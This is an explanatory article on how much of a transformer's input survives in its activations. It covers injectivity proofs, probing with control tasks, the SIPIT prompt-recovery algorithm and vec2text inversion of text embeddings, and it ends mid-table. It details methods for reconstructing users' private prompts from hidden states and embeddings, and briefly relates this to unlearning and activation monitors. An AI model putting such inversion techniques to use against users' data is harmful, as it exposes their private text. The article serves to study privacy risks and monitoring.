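# How much of the input survives in a neural network's activations, and what that means for unlearning and monitoring

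## Activations, and three ways to ask what they keep

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the one before. These intermediate lists are called activations, or hidden states. Unlike the network's weights, which are fixed after training, activations are recomputed for every input. Researchers disagree about whether activations retain the whole input in a scrambled form or only the part the network needs for its output.

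Unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. It can look complete from the model's answers while the activations still contain that knowledge. A monitor that reads activations to catch misuse or deception can use only information that survives in them in a form its decoder can read.

### One sentence through a transformer

A language model given the sentence "Ines flew to Paris on Tuesday." first splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. This sentence has seven tokens if "Ines" counts as one. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a table learned in training. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers update it in turn.

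Llama, like most current language models, is a decoder-only transformer. Each of its layers has two parts. Attention moves material between positions: it scores the vector at one position against the vectors at others, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and forms a weighted average. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, then works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what was there, so that after layer ℓ the vector at a position is

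hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₗ + mₗ)

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and a and m are the outputs of attention and MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, give the sum in this form and leave out the steps that rescale the vectors. The running total is the residual stream, a way of looking at transformers that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It is tempting to conclude that the original token vector must always be there to read. It is one term of the sum, but an observer sees only the total, and later terms can outweigh the first or cancel it.

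Attention in these models is causal, so each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the sum in the weighted average zᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ runs over j ≤ i. The vector at "Paris" therefore contains no information from "Tuesday", however many layers the model has. Only the final position, the full stop, has access to the whole sentence. The model predicts the next token from the vector at that position, called the last-token state. This vector starts as the table entry for a full stop, so anything it later holds about Ines has come through attention.

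### Differences and their size

Whether activations keep the input is really three questions. The first is whether two different inputs produce different activations. The second is how large that difference is compared with noise and rounding error. The third is whether a particular decoder can use the difference, since it may not be able to even when the difference is large enough to measure.

Suppose the sentence had said Wednesday. If the last-token state changes at all, it distinguishes the two sentences. A map f that does this for every pair of different inputs is injective: s ≠ s′ implies f(s) ≠ f(s′). *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers have this property for almost every setting of their weights. Only one input can then produce a given set of activations, and the difficulty, according to *Recovering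 Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), is computing that input efficiently. Injectivity requires only that the states differ, so a difference in the ninth decimal place is enough.

Computers, however, store activations with limited precision. When Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, the closest pair in Llama 3.1 8B lay 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Their method of recovering a prompt tolerates errors smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) ran the same texts through the same models and changed only how many texts the hardware processed at once, which alters the order of the additions and hence the rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, this alone moved Llama's vectors by a median of 1.3 per cent of their length. For a vector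 of length 100, that is a shift of 1.3, about twice the smallest gap in the last layer. But that gap is the smallest among some five billion pairs, and most prompts lie much further apart.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions among sampled prompts at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Finite precision also limits how long prompts can be before some must collide, even if a theorem rules out collisions over the real numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, and an arbitrary token from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond about 3,900 arbitrary tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible last-token states, so some prompts must share one. Ordinary text is far more predictable, so the limit is higher for real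 prompts.

Some inputs become hard to tell apart much sooner. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved that a sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated get ever closer last-token states as the sequence grows, provided that information about position fades with distance. This happens because one more "1" among hundreds hardly changes the weighted average that attention computes. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference came near the limit of machine precision at about 50 repeated digits. Varied digits delayed the collapse, and a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart. Gemini 1.5 showed a similar failure in its answers. When given a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" at a length of about 300. A later paper, *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), treats such collapse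 as one result of mixing positions too thoroughly, which transformers need to learn to guard against. The injectivity theorem still holds, because the distances shrink towards zero without reaching it in exact arithmetic, and only rounding makes the states identical.

### Information, with and without limits on the reader

Information theory has a measure that seems made for the purpose. The entropy H(Y) is the average uncertainty about a variable Y, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. The mutual information is the difference:

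I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If Y is the day on which Ines flew and all seven days are equally likely, H(Y) is about 2.8 bits, and an activation that determines the day carries all 2.8. But the definition assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. In a network without noise, if no two inputs share an activation, the activation leaves no uncertainty about the input, and every layer gets the maximum score whatever it does. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, ran into this problem in small test cases on image patches, and had to add random noise to the activations before mutual information could distinguish one encoder from another. With noise added, the measure depends on how far apart the activations are.

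Mutual information obeys the data processing inequality. For any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

so that computing on data never increases what the data reveal about something else. Activations cannot carry more information than the input about anything, and the vectors at one layer, taken together, cannot carry more than the vectors at the layer below. For a single position this does not hold. The vector at the full stop begins with no information about the day of the flight and can acquire it from the other positions.

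Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited reader with a specified set V of predictive models, for instance all linear classifiers. Write Hᵥ(Y|X) for the lowest average prediction loss (the negative log of the probability given to the true answer) that any member of V reaches when it sees X, and Hᵥ(Y|∅) for the lowest that any member reaches without seeing X. The usable information, or V-information, is

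Iᵥ(X→Y) = Hᵥ(Y|∅) − Hᵥ(Y|X)

When V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, usable information can be 0 even when the input fully determines Y. For example, let a and b be two fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. The pair (a, b) determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best linear classifier on the pair does no better than guessing, so the usable information for linear classifiers is 0. If a layer then computes whether a and b differ and stores the result as a separate number, a linear classifier can read Y from that number, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

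The extra layer adds no information about Y. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after it, so the data processing inequality holds. Without that layer, a decoder with its own hidden layer could do the same computation and recover the same bit. A decoder with enough computing power thus seems to add information that was already there. Xu and colleagues describe V-information as violating the inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) argues that there is no violation because processing only makes existing information more usable. They differ in wording, since the inequality applies to mutual information and not to V-information. Encryption is the extreme case, which Xu and colleagues use as an example. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but almost no usable information for a reader who cannot break the cipher.

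### Probes

In practice researchers estimate usable information with probes. A probe is a small model trained on a frozen network's activations to predict some property of the input. The simplest is linear, ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned, and g turns scores into probabilities. Probes need little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway, and Khatri notes that they now run as misuse monitors on deployed models. In Khatri's tests on film-review sentiment and spam, rounding differences from changes in batch size and number format altered only 0.076 per cent of verdicts at the end of the prompt. Inputs that differ in such coarse properties presumably have activations much further apart than rounding moves them, but this may not hold for inputs that differ only in a single digit or name.

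A probe's high accuracy does not by itself show that the activations encode the property, because the probe may have detected something else, such as which word it was looking at, and learned the rest from its training labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, observed that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from an encoding that loses no information. To measure how much probes learn this way, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained probes on these labels as well. A probe has to memorise the labels to do well on this control task. On vectors from ELMo, an earlier language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 on random ones, a margin of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and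 92.8, a margin of only 4.5. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy on real parts of speech than its first, but a larger margin over the control.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the preference for simple probes. They argued that if probing means estimating mutual information, every probe gives a lower bound, the best probe gives the tightest one, and there is no difference between learning the task and finding it in the activations. They also showed that if every sentence gets its own vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does, so the quantity being estimated doesn't depend on the network. *Pareto Probing* (2020) accepted this derivation and took it as a reason to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity. The right choice of probe seems to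 depend on the purpose. Finding out what an attacker could extract calls for the strongest decoder available, though even its failure proves little, since a stronger one may exist. A weak decoder with a good control is better for finding out what the network has already computed.

Controls also have weaknesses. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a method favoured by other tests scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, and it questions the assumption that such a score can come only from the probe. Researchers now design the control around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes states from a model's written-out reasoning, shuffles the labels among states at the same position so that position alone cannot explain the result. All 50 of its main probes beat that control.

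Another common baseline is a network of the same design with random weights. Spiridonov and colleagues found that in 10 of 13 image models, a linear decoder recovered less of a layer's input, on average, from the trained layers than from random ones. Successful recovery may therefore not be a result of training. It also doesn't show that the model uses the recovered information. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

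### Input detail and stored knowledge

The day Ines flew is a detail of the input, so if the activations contain it, it came from the sentence rather than from training. The model can supply the fact that Paris is the capital of France only from its weights, because the sentence does not mention it. Studies that Barez and colleagues survey place much of this stored factual knowledge in the MLPs, which can work like lookup tables, where a pattern in the incoming vector triggers a particular addition to the residual stream. As the model processes "Paris", an MLP may add something that corresponds to "France", and the vector then holds both details of the input and stored knowledge.

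This is consistent with the data processing inequality. Mutual information assumes a reader who already knows which country each city is in, and that reader can infer the country from the word "Paris" before any layer has run. The network's weights put the country into a form that a simple decoder can read. If Paris was among the probe's training labels, the probe may have learned the answer from them, so a fairer test trains the probe on other cities and then tries it on Paris.

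The distinction between weights and activations also matters legally. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that a language model's weights are not personal data, because training turns the data into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues respond that this argument concerns training data in the weights and does not apply to hidden states, which encode the user's exact text and, in their view, deserve the same protection as the prompt.

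## Recovering a prompt exactly from the states at every position

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states encode the user's exact text, based on a theorem and an algorithm. The theorem is that, in almost every model, no two prompts have the same last-token state. The algorithm reconstructs the prompt, but it needs the state at every position of a layer, which is far more data than the last-token state alone.

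### Why collisions have probability zero

Take two different prompts s and s′, and let the model's weights θ vary. Write r(s; θ) for the last-token state. The squared distance between the two states,

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

is zero exactly where the prompts collide, and the proof has to show that this happens for almost no θ.

The proof relies on h being real-analytic, which means that near every point a power series gives its exact values. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic. So are sums, products and compositions of such functions, and quotients whose denominator is never zero. A transformer consists of these operations, provided that its MLPs use a smooth activation function such as GELU or SiLU. All 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use smooth activations, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The proof does not cover the older ReLU function, which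 is flat for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones, because it has a corner at zero.

A real-analytic function that is zero throughout some region, however small, is zero everywhere. So either s and s′ collide for every possible setting of the weights, or the settings at which they collide have measure zero, meaning they take up no volume in the space of all settings. For example, if a model had a single weight θ and the two prompts gave the states θ and θ², the states would collide only at θ = 0 and θ = 1. A weight drawn from a bell curve has probability zero of being exactly 0 or 1.

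One parameter setting that gives the two prompts different last-token states is enough to exclude the first possibility. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, one can switch off the layers, so that the last-token state holds only that token's vector and its position. If they differ earlier, one attention head can make the last position attend almost wholly to the first mismatch. For each pair of prompts, the parameter settings that produce identical states therefore have zero volume. A finite vocabulary and a finite context length allow only finitely many pairs, so these settings also have zero volume when combined across all pairs. Random initialisation therefore gives every prompt a different last-token state with probability one.

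Training could still undo this if it steered many different starting points into the collision set. One step of gradient descent moves the weights from θ to

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ)

where L is the loss and η the step size. The step can stretch or bend a region of weight space, but it flattens volume only where its Jacobian determinant, which measures local change in volume, is zero. That determinant is itself real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so such points have measure zero too. It follows that no finite number of steps can squeeze a spread-out distribution of starting weights into the collision set. The proof covers step sizes between 0 and 1 and any choice of training batches. von Strauss extends the argument to Adam, a widely used optimiser, but leaves out gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both of which are common in practice.

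Exceptions are easy to build by hand. If two vocabulary items have the same starting vector, exchanging them changes nothing in any layer. Two identical position vectors can have a similar effect if the other weights suppress every other sign of word order. Rounding is a less contrived exception. A computer can store only finitely many settings of the weights, and a finite set has measure zero. Strictly speaking, a result that holds outside some set of measure zero therefore guarantees nothing about any model that runs on a computer, so the evidence for real models has to come from measurement.

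In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) extended the injectivity theorem from hidden states to the model's output probabilities, so in theory these alone determine the prompt. They then tried to infer a hidden instruction from number sequences written by a model that had been told to love a particular animal. In 18 of 20 attempts, their method produced a paraphrase of the instruction that named the animal, while seven of the eight rival methods never named it. Because the theorem covers both hidden states and outputs, it can't show where in the network a detail becomes hard to recover.

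### SIPIT on a vocabulary of three words

The algorithm, SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via ITerative updates), recovers the prompt one token at a time. Because attention is causal, the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens. Once SIPIT has recovered the first t − 1, it can run the model on each candidate for the next token until one reproduces the observed state.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of a, b and c, the prompt is "a b", and each state has just two numbers. With invented values, the search looks like this:

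| Known so far | State if next is a | State if next is b | State if next is c | Observed state | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (4, 4) | (1, 0) | a |
| a | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | (6, 0) | (3, 4) | b |

Recovering a prompt one token at a time takes at most V trials per position, where V is the vocabulary size. A prompt of T tokens therefore takes at most T × V trials, even though there are Vᵀ possible prompts. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the maximum is about a million trials, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

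The example also shows how much noise SIPIT can tolerate. The closest two candidates in the second row are 5 apart, and SIPIT's tolerance is half the smallest gap between candidates, or 2.5. If noise shifts the observed state to (3.5, 3), it no longer equals any candidate, but b is still clearly the nearest. Von Strauss shows that half the smallest gap is also the most that a set of states can tolerate in general, since any larger error could move the two closest states to the midpoint between them and make them identical.

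On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying the candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour, and an older gradient-based method recovered none. Ten of the prompts were random strings of tokens. In a further test with prompts of 100 tokens, SIPIT recovered 50 random strings exactly, and somewhat faster than ordinary sentences. The random strings are stronger evidence because knowledge of English doesn't help in guessing them, so the detail can only have come from the states.

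Each state, however, has to identify only one token. SIPIT has already recovered all the earlier tokens, and the state began as that token's starting vector. The states have ample room for this information. In Llama 3.1 8B, one layer's states take up about 3,900 times as much storage as the prompt. The limit on how many arbitrary tokens a single vector can distinguish doesn't affect SIPIT, because it gets a new vector with every token.

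Recovering a prompt from the last-token state alone is much harder, because that one vector has to distinguish whole prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues state that their theorem makes this possible in principle, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) used a trained decoder to recover about half the tokens of 16-token texts from the last-token state.

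### Searching for collisions

The 100,000 prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues compared came from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text corpus and Python code. They counted two states as colliding if they lay within 0.000001 of each other, and found no such pair in any model or layer. The smallest distances were:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
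| Mistral 7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories 33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 14B (4-bit weights) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The last-layer figures vary within the paper, which elsewhere gives a minimum of 1.274 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.136 for Mistral, presumably from a different run or sample. The growth with depth is also less reassuring than it looks, because Von Strauss found that the vectors themselves get longer from layer to layer, and that the smallest distances stay roughly constant when divided by the average length.

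Rounding noise also grows with depth. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) ran 50 school math problems through TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in two different 16-bit formats. The states differed by 0.0021 at the first layer and 0.93 at the last, a 445-fold increase. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between prompts grew 620-fold. The comparison is only rough because the models are different, but noise and distances seem to grow at a similar rate.

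Whether SIPIT works depends on the gap between the states of different continuations of the same prefix. The distances in the table are instead minima over a sample of prompts that mostly have little in common, and the relevant gap may be smaller or larger. A second experiment came closer to measuring it. Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model and again no collision, in GPT-2 Small and in Google's Gemma 3 1B. That count fits Gemma, whose vocabulary allows about 34 billion pairs per prompt, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give only about 13 billion pairs in total.

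A separate test on GPT-2 Small compared the states produced by appending 1,000 different tokens to each of 100 prompts. The smallest distance between any two continuations of a prompt, averaged over the prompts, rose from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the last. At those distances, the closest match to a state would still be the correct token if the error in the state were less than half the distance, or about 0.9 in the first layer and 2.3 in the last. However, the full vocabulary is 50 times larger, and adding tokens can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it. Some prompts also have smaller distances than the average, so they would tolerate less error.

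The researchers also tested whether the last-token state keeps details that the model doesn't need to predict the next word. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the closest two states were still 6.2 apart. The state evidently keeps some trace of the passage, but the distance doesn't measure how much of the passage one could recover from the state.

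Compressing a model by rounding its weights, rather than its states, produces a slightly different model whose states can still be as finely graded as before. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded weights to 8 and to 4 bits and found no collisions. They write that this more than doubled the smallest distances, but in their own figures the rise with 4-bit weights is 79 per cent for Llama and 54 per cent for Mistral. SIPIT also recovered 50 ten-token prompts perfectly from each of these two models with 4-bit weights. Nikolaou and colleagues present this as robustness to noise. But if the search used the same rounded model that had produced the states, the candidates contained the same rounding errors, and there was little noise to overcome.

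Rounding the states themselves merges nearby values. When von Strauss rounded them to 4 bits per number, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. He also shows that, with d numbers per state, evenly spaced rounding cannot cause a collision if its step is smaller than the smallest distance between two prompts' states divided by √d. For Llama, √d is 64, so with a smallest distance of 0.620, steps below about 0.01 are safe. Coarser steps may also be harmless, since the limit assumes that the errors add up in the worst possible way.

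### Long and repetitive prompts

Small gaps arise without deliberate rounding in the long, repetitive prompts that Barbero and colleagues studied, because adding one more copy of the last token hardly changes the average that attention computes.

Suppose attention weighs all positions equally, and a prompt contains one token with the value 0 followed by 50 tokens with the value 1. The average is 50/51, or 0.9804. A 51st token with the value 1 raises it to 51/52, or 0.9808. Bfloat16 rounds both averages to 0.9805, so the difference is lost. A real model has more chances to preserve the difference because it has thousands of numbers per state and many attention heads, but the same dilution occurs in each of them.

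This seems to conflict with a finding by Nikolaou and colleagues, who saw the smallest distances in GPT-2 rise with prompt length and then level off. But they compared sampled texts, and two long texts usually differ in many places. Von Strauss measured how far the state moves per changed token in the hardest pairs, and found that this movement tended to shrink as prompts grew longer, especially in larger models. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues found are consistent with this. Most were pairs of nearly identical Python code in which one piece had a few extra line breaks at the end.

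SIPIT receives one state per token, so it can tell 50 ones from 51 by counting the states. The model can't do this because it predicts the next token from the last-token state alone. Barbero and colleagues conclude that counting becomes impossible in some cases at finite precision, however well the model has learned the task.

They also derive a bound on how sensitive the last token's state can be to each token in the prompt. The bound depends on the number of routes from that token through the layers to the last position. Early tokens have many routes, while the last token has only one, straight up through its own position. This fits the behaviour of Gemini 1.5, which was much better at reporting a zero at the start of a long row of ones than at the end.

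Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a probe or an inversion method never fails because the information is missing. This is true in exact arithmetic and, as far as the searches show, for ordinary prompts of moderate length. It does not hold for a last-token state at 16-bit precision after a long repetitive prompt, because rounding may have erased the difference between that state and the state of another prompt.

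### Recovery without checking every candidate

SIPIT accepts a token only after the model has reproduced the observed state. Other methods accept a likely token, and their mistakes give some idea of which details are hard to recover. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, published in July 2026, tested one such method on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. The method adjusts a vector in place of the unknown token until the model's state is close to the observed one, then looks for the nearest real tokens. With up to 2,000 nearby tokens considered per position, it recovered 66.9 per cent of 450 ten-token prompts exactly. With up to 10,000 and a longer search, it recovered 97.5 per cent of 200 prompts. The larger search did not change the states, so most of the earlier errors were failures of the method rather than signs of missing information. When both methods were run on the same 100 prompts,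 SIPIT recovered all of them and was at least 27 times faster.

Errors fell mainly on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and the comma, while names and technical terms usually came back intact. The paper's explanation is that the starting vectors of common words lie close together, so a slight error is enough to yield a neighbouring word. If so, the sensitive parts of a text are the easiest to recover. But the analysis doesn't divide the error counts by how often each kind of token occurs, and "the" is so much more frequent than any surname that it would produce more errors even if both were equally hard to recover.

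Someone who has the states and the model can also check a reconstruction without seeing the original prompt, by running the model on the reconstruction and comparing the resulting states with the observed ones. The states matched almost perfectly when the method had recovered the prompt correctly, and the mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger when a token was wrong. A gap this large presumably depends on both sets of states being computed with nearly the same arithmetic.

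*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) covers larger models and much longer prompts. It focuses on services that split a model between a user's device and a server, and on outside auditors who receive hidden states for safety checks. In both cases, the states leave the user's control on the assumption that deep layers are too abstract to reveal the text. The researchers first tested two methods on the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, using 479 instructions of at most 63 tokens. One method searches freely for the starting vectors that would produce the observed states. The other builds these vectors from a fixed set of components, which keeps the search stable in deep layers. Token F1 measures the overlap between recovered and original tokens on a scale from 0 to 100.

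| Layer | Search | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | free | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | free | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | fixed components | 48.2% | 82.6 |
| 16 | fixed components | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | fixed components | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | fixed components | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Depth evidently makes the search harder, but the falling scores don't establish whether it also removes information about the input. At layer 8, the share of exact recoveries from the same states is 6 or 48 per cent, depending on the search. Token overlap is also higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, although layer 24 is computed entirely from layer 16. The researchers suspect this is because the search at layer 16 stopped improving after 20,000 steps, while the one at layer 24 continued to 30,000. SIPIT, which checks its candidates, needed only slightly more time in deep layers than in shallow ones.

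The tests on longer texts used the middle layer of Llama 3 8B. A medical query of 4,112 tokens, more than a single vector could hold if the tokens were arbitrary, was recovered with a token F1 of 86.9. With the best settings, the average F1 over the 25 longest prompts was 97.9 for mental-health queries and 96.7 for medical ones, but none of these prompts was recovered without errors. Many wrong tokens were close in meaning to the right ones. In one case "friend" became "boyfriend" because the starting vector for "boyfriend" was nearer to the result of the search, while the correct word ranked third. Such an error preserves the gist but changes a fact. Recovery was more accurate for Qwen2.5-Coder, a model specialised in programming, where 50 to 64 per cent of long coding prompts were recovered without any error.

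These searches require the model's exact weights. When the researchers had only an approximate copy of a model derived from Llama 3, token F1 on the mental-health queries was 43 at best. So they also trained a separate language model, T5, to translate states into text, which requires examples of states but not the weights. T5 recovered 61 per cent of short instructions exactly when they were similar to its training data, more than either search had managed with Llama 2. On long coding prompts, which were unlike its training data, it produced nothing meaningful from the states of Llama 3.1 8B, although the search had reached F1 scores above 92 on such prompts with the closely related Llama 3 8B. The coding prompts were almost certainly still in the states, but T5 had not learned to decode them, so the states contained little usable information for T5 and a great deal for the search.

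Noise also disrupts the search much more easily than it disrupts T5. The search failed under even the weakest random noise that Dong and colleagues added to the states to protect them, as expected of a method that needs a close match. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits had almost no effect on T5. Noise on the token vectors at the input eventually blocked it, but only at a level that also reduced the protected model to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At a lower noise level, the model already scored below 40 per cent, while T5's reconstructions were almost as good as before. Randomly setting 70 per cent or more of each state to zero also reduced the model to guessing, but T5's output still scored above 70 out of 100 for similarity to the original text.

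That last figure may overstate the privacy risk. The score measures how similar two texts are in meaning, as judged by an embedding model, and even reconstructions without a single correct token scored 44 in the same paper. On the same mental-health queries, reconstructions from the approximate copy of the model had a similarity of 72 but a token F1 of only 43. A reconstruction can therefore score just above 70 by getting the topic right, even if most of its words are wrong.

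## Recovering text from a single vector

SIPIT works because it has a separate state for every token, but often only one vector is available for a whole text. Search systems, for example, usually store each passage as a single vector called an embedding. A dedicated model computes embeddings so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A language model's last-token state is also a single vector computed from the whole text.

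An embedding has enough storage space for a short text, but searching for that text is difficult. Thirty-two arbitrary tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 take about 480 bits, and an embedding of 768 numbers at 16 bits each has 12,288. SIPIT can confirm the first token before it searches for the second, but a single vector depends on all the tokens at once, so one can test only complete guesses, of which there are about 10¹⁴⁴.

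### Guessing, re-embedding and correcting

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a method called vec2text that improves a guess in rounds. It looks for the text x̂ whose embedding comes closest in direction to the target embedding e:

x̂ = argmaxₓ cos(φ(x), e)

Here φ is the embedding model, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The attacker needs to be able to send texts to φ and get their embeddings back, but doesn't need its weights.

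A version of T5, trained on pairs of texts and embeddings, first guesses the text from the target embedding e alone. Vec2text embeds this guess and gives a second T5, the corrector, the guess, its embedding, e, and the difference between the two embeddings. The corrector writes a new guess, and vec2text repeats the correction step. The strongest version keeps several candidates in each round and ranks them by their similarity to the target.

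One test sentence was about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess had the right name, but gave his profession only as artist and his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen. Its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second guess had both professions and the right year, and its similarity was 0.99 even though the day and town of birth were still wrong. The third was missing only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

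With up to 50 rounds of correction, vec2text exactly recovered 92 per cent of 32-token Wikipedia passages from the embeddings of GTR-base, an open model. The first guesses had a token F1 of 67, but none matched exactly. Most of the improvement came from re-embedding the guesses. In a separate comparison that did not rank several candidates, 50 rounds gave 52.0 per cent exact matches, while a corrector that was not given the embeddings of its own guesses reached 4.2 per cent. The choice of first guess hardly mattered, since after 20 rounds, starting from random tokens gave 50.0 per cent exact matches, compared with 51.6 per cent when starting from T5's guess.

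Exact recovery fell steeply with length. Vec2text recovered 60.9 per cent of 32-token passages exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 embeddings, but only 8.0 per cent of passages averaging 81 tokens. The longer passages still had a token F1 of 84, so most of the words were right.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated these experiments with the published weights. They recovered 94.0 per cent of the 32-token Wikipedia passages and 8.1 per cent of the 81-token ones, which confirms both original figures. On other collections their results were often worse. For biomedical abstracts of about 127 tokens, they measured a BLEU score (overlap in runs of up to four words, from 0 to 100) of 8.6, compared with 22.8 in the original. They suspect that Morris and colleagues used other versions of the model and, for some collections, as few as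 90 samples.

They also found that the inverters worked best on texts as long as those in their training data. The published inverter for OpenAI embeddings, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8 per cent of passages cut to 32 tokens. Morris and colleagues had trained a separate model for that length but never released it. The embeddings were of the same kind in both cases, so the inverter was responsible for the failure. Short length can't be the whole explanation, because the same inverter reached a BLEU score of 95.1 on Quora questions of about 16 tokens. One difference is that the questions are complete texts, while the passages were cut at the 32nd token regardless of where a sentence ended.

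Small changes to the embedding also make vec2text less accurate. Morris and colleagues added random noise that lowered a search system's accuracy by about 2 per cent and reduced BLEU to 13 per cent of its original value. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in the embeddings to 8 bits, which barely changed search accuracy on any of five collections but lowered BLEU by between 24 and 68 per cent. In both tests, the inverter was trained on unaltered embeddings. Morris and colleagues point out that one trained on noisy embeddings might do better, so we can't tell from these results how much detail the changes destroyed.

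### What the scores measure

When a reconstruction is not exact, whether it counts as a success depends on the metric. Suppose the original is "Ines flew to Paris on Tuesday" and a decoder returns "On Friday Ines flew to Rome".

| Metric | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | the whole text | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | single words | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2 | pairs of neighbouring words | 0.40 |
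| ROUGE-L | the longest series of words in the same order, gaps allowed | 0.50 |
| BERTScore | the similarity of word vectors | 0.95 |
| Judged entities | people, places and organisations, rated by a language model | 0.4 |
| Judged topic | the main subject, rated by a language model | 1.0 |

The two sentences share four of their six words, so ROUGE-1 is 4/6. They share two of five word pairs ("Ines flew" and "flew to"), and their longest common series is "Ines flew to", which is three of the six words. When the texts differ in length, ROUGE combines the fraction of the original that the decoder recovered with the fraction of the decoder's output that is correct.

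BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. These come from word vectors computed by a language model, so the score can't be worked out by hand. The 0.95 assumes similarities of 0.99 for the four shared words, 0.85 for Paris and Rome, and 0.90 for Tuesday and Friday. The two judged scores are also plausible values, not measurements. A judge could fairly give the reconstruction full marks for topic even though its destination and day are both wrong.

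### Commercial embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained vec2text for two newer commercial models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base. Training for each commercial model took about 61 hours on five GPUs. They then tested 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table gives the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

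| Category | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8 | 31.6 | 47.4 |
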